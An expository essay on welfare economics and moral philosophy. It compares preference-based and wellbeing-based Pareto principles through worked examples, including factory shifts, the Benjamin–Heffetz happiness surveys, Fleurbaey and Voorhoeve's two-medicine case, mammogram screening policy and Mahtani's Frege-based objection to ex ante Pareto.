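An observer who cannot work out what people would want if they were not mistaken could instead ask how well their lives go. Welfare-Pareto does not favour the poisoned well or the cheap tobacco, however many people want them, and the observer can apply it without tracing where anyone's preferences came from. But he needs a way to measure wellbeing, and plausible measures can give different results.

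### Choosing a measure

Suppose a factory's 100 workers can move to long shifts at high pay (x) or keep short shifts at lower pay (y), and the choice affects them all in the same way. Under x they are tired and see less of their friends, so they feel worse on a typical day. But they are proud of what they earn and rate their lives as a whole more highly. They learn more skills, but their health suffers.

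| Measure | x: long shifts | y: short shifts | Verdict under welfare-Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt happiness (0–10) | 6 | 7 | y is better |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 8 | 7 | x is better |
| Objective goods | More skill, worse health | Less skill, better health | No ranking |

The workers' interests do not conflict and nobody is mistaken about the shifts, so the verdicts differ only because the measures differ. An objective list theorist could rank the options by weighing health against skill, but another theorist with the same list might give health and skill different weights. An observer who required all three measures to agree could not rank these options.

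Asking the workers which measure they favour would reintroduce their preferences. Their answers might also depend on the shifts they already work, since people's standards for a satisfying life can adapt to what they have.

### What people choose and what they expect to make them happier

Replacing preference with happiness would change little if people always chose what they thought would make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested whether they do in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 Cornell students. Each person read about one or more imaginary decisions, such as choosing between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about 6. Most people said both which option they would choose and which would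 make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly between decisions. The students' figures below leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way, and rounding affects some totals.

| Decision | Who answered | Both answers matched | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
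|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Telephone sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting work or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

If the mismatches were only careless answers, they should go in both directions about equally often, as they do for the apple and the orange. But most of the other mismatches go in one direction. In all seven decisions where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose that option than to expect it to make them happier.

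Seventy per cent of the students chose the practical career, and half of them expected to be happier doing the work that interested them. A group made up only of students who chose the career would unanimously prefer it, so preference-Pareto would rank it higher. But if wellbeing is happiness and the students predict it correctly, the career would be worse for about half of the group, so welfare-Pareto would not rank either option above the other.

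Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained the choices that happiness did not. Happiness was still by far the best single predictor, accounting for 38 per cent of the variation in the students' choices. Adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41 per cent, though for the career decision it raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent.

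The study is limited because the choices were hypothetical and people predicted their happiness instead of experiencing it. Asking one person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap. The average difference in the share favouring an option was 7.4 percentage points when different people answered each question and 10.8 when the same people answered both. On the other hand, a single pair of options can miss people who would give up happiness if the terms were different. Some Denver patients chose between a high income and a lasting legacy at three levels of income. About 12 per cent gave conflicting answers at any one level, but 22 per cent did so at one or more levels.

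Some psychologists treat such conflicts as mistakes. Only 7 per cent of the students said any conflicting answers they had given were a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they might regret such a choice. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, an article about this research, suggests that scientists may have misinterpreted what people want. Benjamin and colleagues take no side on whether choices or happiness are the better guide to welfare.

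Their data could not settle it, because people give up happiness for different reasons. A student who chooses a less happy life for its sense of purpose may be no worse off, since purpose is a plausible item on an objective list, but one who chooses it for her family's happiness may be sacrificing some of her own wellbeing.

### Hausman's case against happiness

Benjamin and colleagues also tried asking some of the students whether they would choose to live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Some chose the world with these freedoms while expecting to be happier without them, and they significantly outnumbered those who did the reverse. An observer who measured wellbeing by happiness would have to conclude that the first group had chosen the worse world for themselves.

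In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman argued against replacing preferences with happiness. He thought the idea of happiness was too ambiguous, and the objections to equating it with wellbeing too serious, for the change to help economists. He also criticised Daniel Kahneman's proposal to measure wellbeing by "objective happiness", the sum of a person's momentary pleasures. Hausman allowed that information about happiness can sometimes be useful, but he thought preferences were the better measure, even though he denies that wellbeing consists in satisfying them.

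The surveys give some support to the charge of ambiguity. The Denver patients' choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time and with expected happiness 17 per cent. An economist who wanted to maximise "happiness" would have to decide which of the two to ask about.

Hausman's case is stronger against replacing preferences with happiness in general than against using happiness where preferences are known to be unreliable. On his account, when smokers want cheap tobacco out of weakness of will, their choices are poor evidence of what is good for them. A survey of how they feel under each policy might then be better evidence.

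### An official who disagrees with everyone

Suppose all the factory workers prefer the long shifts, but an official says the short shifts are better for each of them. Many people would call this paternalism. They may object that he claims to know better than the workers what is good for them, or they may fear that he is about to overrule them.

Ranking y above x does not permit anyone to overrule the workers and impose y. As with the tobacco tax, they may have a right to choose the worse option.

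A consequentialist cannot give this answer, because she thinks one should always bring about the best outcome. But she can point out that short shifts by order and short shifts by choice are different options. People value control over their lives, as the students' answers suggest, so an order could leave the workers worse off than the long shifts they wanted. However, if the well contains arsenic, the villagers lose far more by drinking from it than by having an official close it, and the consequentialist would have to support closing it against their wishes.

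The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. In principle, welfare-Pareto depends on the workers' wellbeing, not the official's opinion of it, so if he is wrong about what is good for them, y is not better. In practice, someone has to judge what is good for them. Suppose the workers would pick the option that is better for them eight times out of ten, and the official seven times out of ten. An official who accepts welfare-Pareto and knows these figures should usually defer to the workers. Welfare-Pareto can therefore support deferring to people's preferences, though for a different reason.

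An official can also advise people without deciding for them. But even an adviser who knows exactly what is good for people may not know how an option will turn out.

### Two children and two medicines

When outcomes are uncertain, an observer can apply welfare-Pareto ex ante, ranking one option above another if it gives everyone higher expected wellbeing. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue against this principle in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012).

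They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger called Teresa can make one of two medicines and must give both boys the same one. The safe medicine will leave both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The risky medicine will leave one with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each boy is equally likely to get perfect sight.

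| Medicine | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 for each |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 for each |

The utilities measure wellbeing. They reflect what an ideally rational guardian would prefer for each boy, considering only that boy's own interests. Nobody has a false belief or disagrees about the odds, so this is not spurious unanimity. Ex ante welfare-Pareto favours the risky medicine.

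Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this result in four steps:

1. Teresa rightly gives extra weight to helping whoever is worse off. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would prefer 0.8 for both boys to 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill.
2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would prefer the safe medicine for the same reason.
3. So she knows now that she would prefer the safe medicine whatever she learned.
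4. By their *principle of full information*, if one would rightly rank two options the same way however things turned out, one should rank them that way now. So Teresa should choose the safe medicine.

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) supports this kind of reasoning by imagining an all-knowing adviser who shares the decision-maker's values. If such an adviser told Teresa which medicine to choose, she should obviously follow the advice. She has no such adviser, but she can work out what one would advise.

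The argument depends heavily on its first step. A utilitarian would reject that step, because the risky medicine gives the boys 1.65 in total and the safe one gives them 1.6. Someone who cares only a little about inequality might reject it too. Fleurbaey measures the value of an unequal outcome by its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. For utilities of 1 and 0.65, this is 0.825 by the ordinary average, which ignores inequality. It is 0.806 by the geometric mean, which gives some priority to the worse-off boy, and 0.788 by the harmonic mean, which gives him more. Only the last is below the 0.8 that the safe medicine guarantees.

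Harsanyi's theorem implies that this conflict is hard to avoid. If the observer must add up people's utilities with fixed weights, he cannot give someone's wellbeing more weight because that person is badly off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep priority for the worse off and give up the Pareto principle in such cases. Like the ex post school, they judge by final outcomes, even though everyone here agrees on the probabilities.

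### Mammograms for women in their forties

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer experts that advises on preventive medicine. The panel recommended against routine mammograms every two years for women aged 40 to 49. By their account, it judged that for each woman the expected harms, such as distress and further tests after a false alarm, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped some women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

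Some invented figures show how both claims can be true. Suppose screening costs each of 1,000 women 1 unit of wellbeing, and catches a cancer in one of them, who gains 900 units. Nobody knows who she is. Each woman can expect to gain 900/1,000 = 0.9 and lose 1, so screening is worse for her by 0.1, and ex ante welfare-Pareto ranks it lower. However things turn out, though, one woman is 899 units better off with screening and 999 are 1 unit worse off. An observer who gives enough priority to the worst off would favour screening whoever the one woman is, and by the principle of full information he should favour it now. (If he really knew who she was, he could test her alone, but the principle ranks only the options he actually has.)

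Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would have been wrong for the panel to advise women to have the test, because each woman would decide for herself, with her doctor acting as her agent, and could expect the test to be bad for her. But they think that public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly. They imagine the panel moving money from services that slightly benefit every woman to equipment that produces fewer false alarms. Each woman could then expect to gain from the test, though not from the whole package. They argue that the panel might have reason to choose the package because it would prevent many early deaths.

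The panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, left the decision to individual women in their forties in 2016. Its *Breast Cancer* (2024) instead recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74, and concludes with moderate certainty that this has a moderate net benefit. Using models, it estimates that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more breast cancer deaths over the lifetimes of every 1,000 women screened. It also cites a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026) reports that the advice was still in force in October 2026 and that the panel had not met since March 2025.

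If the panel's new estimate is right, women in their forties can expect to gain from screening, and ex ante welfare-Pareto no longer conflicts with concern for the worst off. But the estimate is still disputed. In *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo…* (2026), the American College of Physicians warns that for women in their forties the harms may outweigh the uncertain benefits, and advises them to discuss the decision with their doctors. Two radiologists' organisations responded that women should have a mammogram every year from 40, according to HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026). The argument about the two boys does not help resolve this dispute, which is about the size of the harms and benefits.

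### Where the argument stops and how a defender can reply

The principle of full information applies only when one option would be preferable however things turned out. Suppose Adam were the only child. Teresa would want the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he would not, so the principle does not apply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that she may then choose whichever medicine has the higher expected value for him. They also do not challenge ex ante Pareto when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together.

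Fleurbaey thinks that in such cases an observer should follow everyone's expected utility. He criticises some egalitarians for making the observer more cautious than the people affected even when a gamble creates no inequality, and calls this a kind of paternalism. His own method avoids this by having the observer first find the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome, and then take the probability-weighted average. If each person has the same utility as everyone else in each outcome, the average equals each person's expected utility.

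Fairness can also change which medicine Teresa should choose. Some philosophers think an unequal outcome is less unfair if the person who did badly had an equal chance of doing well. Teresa would then have to compare 0.8 for both boys with an unequal outcome in which the unlucky boy had an equal chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that she might reasonably choose the risky medicine if equal chances matter enough. She would still be following the principle of full information, because the equal chance would be part of the outcome whichever boy was lucky.

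A defender of ex ante Pareto can say that Teresa should treat each boy as his own guardian would. If she chooses the safe medicine, each guardian can complain that she turned down a better prospect for his boy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that guardians matter because they speak for the boys' interests, and a guardian with more information does this better. Two fully informed guardians would never both favour the risky medicine, since one of them would know that it would leave his boy worse off than the safe medicine would. Teresa knows that one guardian would object, even though she does not know which.

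They also consider two adults who understand the odds and ask for the risky medicine. A defender could say that giving them the safe one would fail to respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to a preference based on incomplete information promotes autonomy. They add that people's autonomy covers only the choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. This second point would not apply to an official who restricts what people do with their own money or bodies. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also grant that if the adults had hired Teresa to pursue their expected interests, she might have good reason to do as they asked.

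Another defence is that people face many risks over a lifetime. If Adam and Bill faced hundreds of small, independent gambles with good odds, their luck would probably even out, and both would end up better off than if Teresa had always chosen the safe option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could accept this, because a policy of taking the gambles would then almost always produce good final outcomes. This defence does not apply to a single choice that determines how well a child will see for the rest of his life.

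### Whose expected wellbeing

Both sides of this debate assume that, given the observer's probabilities, each person has one level of expected wellbeing under each option. The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that this is false, because the level depends on how the observer refers to the person.

Her argument starts with an example from Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning, without knowing that the two were the same planet. Someone could therefore be sure that she was pointing at Hesperus but doubt that she was pointing at Phosphorus. The same can happen with a person who has two names.

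Mahtani imagines a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients called Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are the same two patients, but she thinks Alice is equally likely to be Ms Smith or Ms Jones. She has one dose of a medicine, which she can give entirely to Ms Smith or split equally between the two patients. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of wellbeing, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0.

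| Option | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the full dose to the first arrival is better in expectation for both patients if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but better for one and worse for the other if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. The patients, the options and her evidence are the same either way. The conflict remains even if the figures for Ms Smith and Ms Jones are expectations rather than final outcomes. For example, if the medicine might fail, Ms Smith's figure becomes an expectation slightly below 10.

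Counting only a person's ordinary name would not solve the problem. "Ms Smith" is an ordinary name too, and Penelope could invent a name for anyone she can describe. She might also learn far more about "the first patient to arrive" than about Alice. Mahtani thinks that choosing which descriptions count would itself be a moral decision, so the principle would no longer rest simply on concern for each person's prospects. She considers two ways to complete the principle's definition without such a choice.

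Under one version, an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected wellbeing under at least one way of picking people out. Suppose one option gives Chris 12 units and Dom nothing, and another gives them 5 each. A fair coin has been tossed, but nobody has seen the result. Let "Frank" be Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and let "Fred" be the other man. Frank and Fred can each expect 6 units from the first option and 5 from the second, so the first counts as better for everyone, even though Dom is certain to get nothing from it. Mahtani shows that in almost all realistic cases this version favours whichever option has the higher expected total wellbeing. It is a form of utilitarianism, and people who are not already utilitarians have no reason to accept it.

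She prefers a version of the principle that requires each person to have at least as much expected wellbeing, and someone to have more, under every way of picking people out. This version doesn't rank Penelope's two options. It doesn't rank Teresa's either, because "the lucky boy" and "the unlucky boy" also pick out Adam and Bill, and the unlucky boy gets 0.65 from the risky medicine and 0.8 from the safe one. An egalitarian can therefore choose the safe medicine without violating this principle.

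The principle still applies when everyone has the same wellbeing in each possible outcome, because it then makes no difference how one picks people out. In Mahtani's example, a risky option gives Harry and Ian 9 units each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and a safe option gives them 4 each. The risky option is better for both, since it gives each an expected wellbeing of 4.5 units. Some *prioritarians*, who give more weight to benefits the worse off a person is, would still rank the safe option higher. If they value each person's wellbeing by its square root, the expected total value is 3 for the risky option and 4 for the safe one. Such prioritarians violate even this weaker principle, whereas Fleurbaey's method respects it here.

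But Mahtani's version seems too weak in other cases. Suppose only Martha faces the gamble, while Neil gets 15 units whatever happens. Neil seems irrelevant to the choice, but including him means the principle no longer ranks the two options. This is because "whoever is Neil if the coin lands heads and Martha if it lands tails" can expect 7.5 units from the risky option and 9.5 from the safe one. Mahtani accepts this result and concludes that such cases are less of a problem for egalitarians and prioritarians than their critics thought. Someone who finds the result absurd could instead look for a good reason to exclude descriptions that combine Martha and Neil in this way.

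That reason would have to allow descriptions that seem to matter morally. In the example of the 1,000 women, screening is slightly worse in expectation for every woman if the observer lists them by name. But one of them is the woman whose cancer the test would catch, and under that description her expected gain is 899 units.
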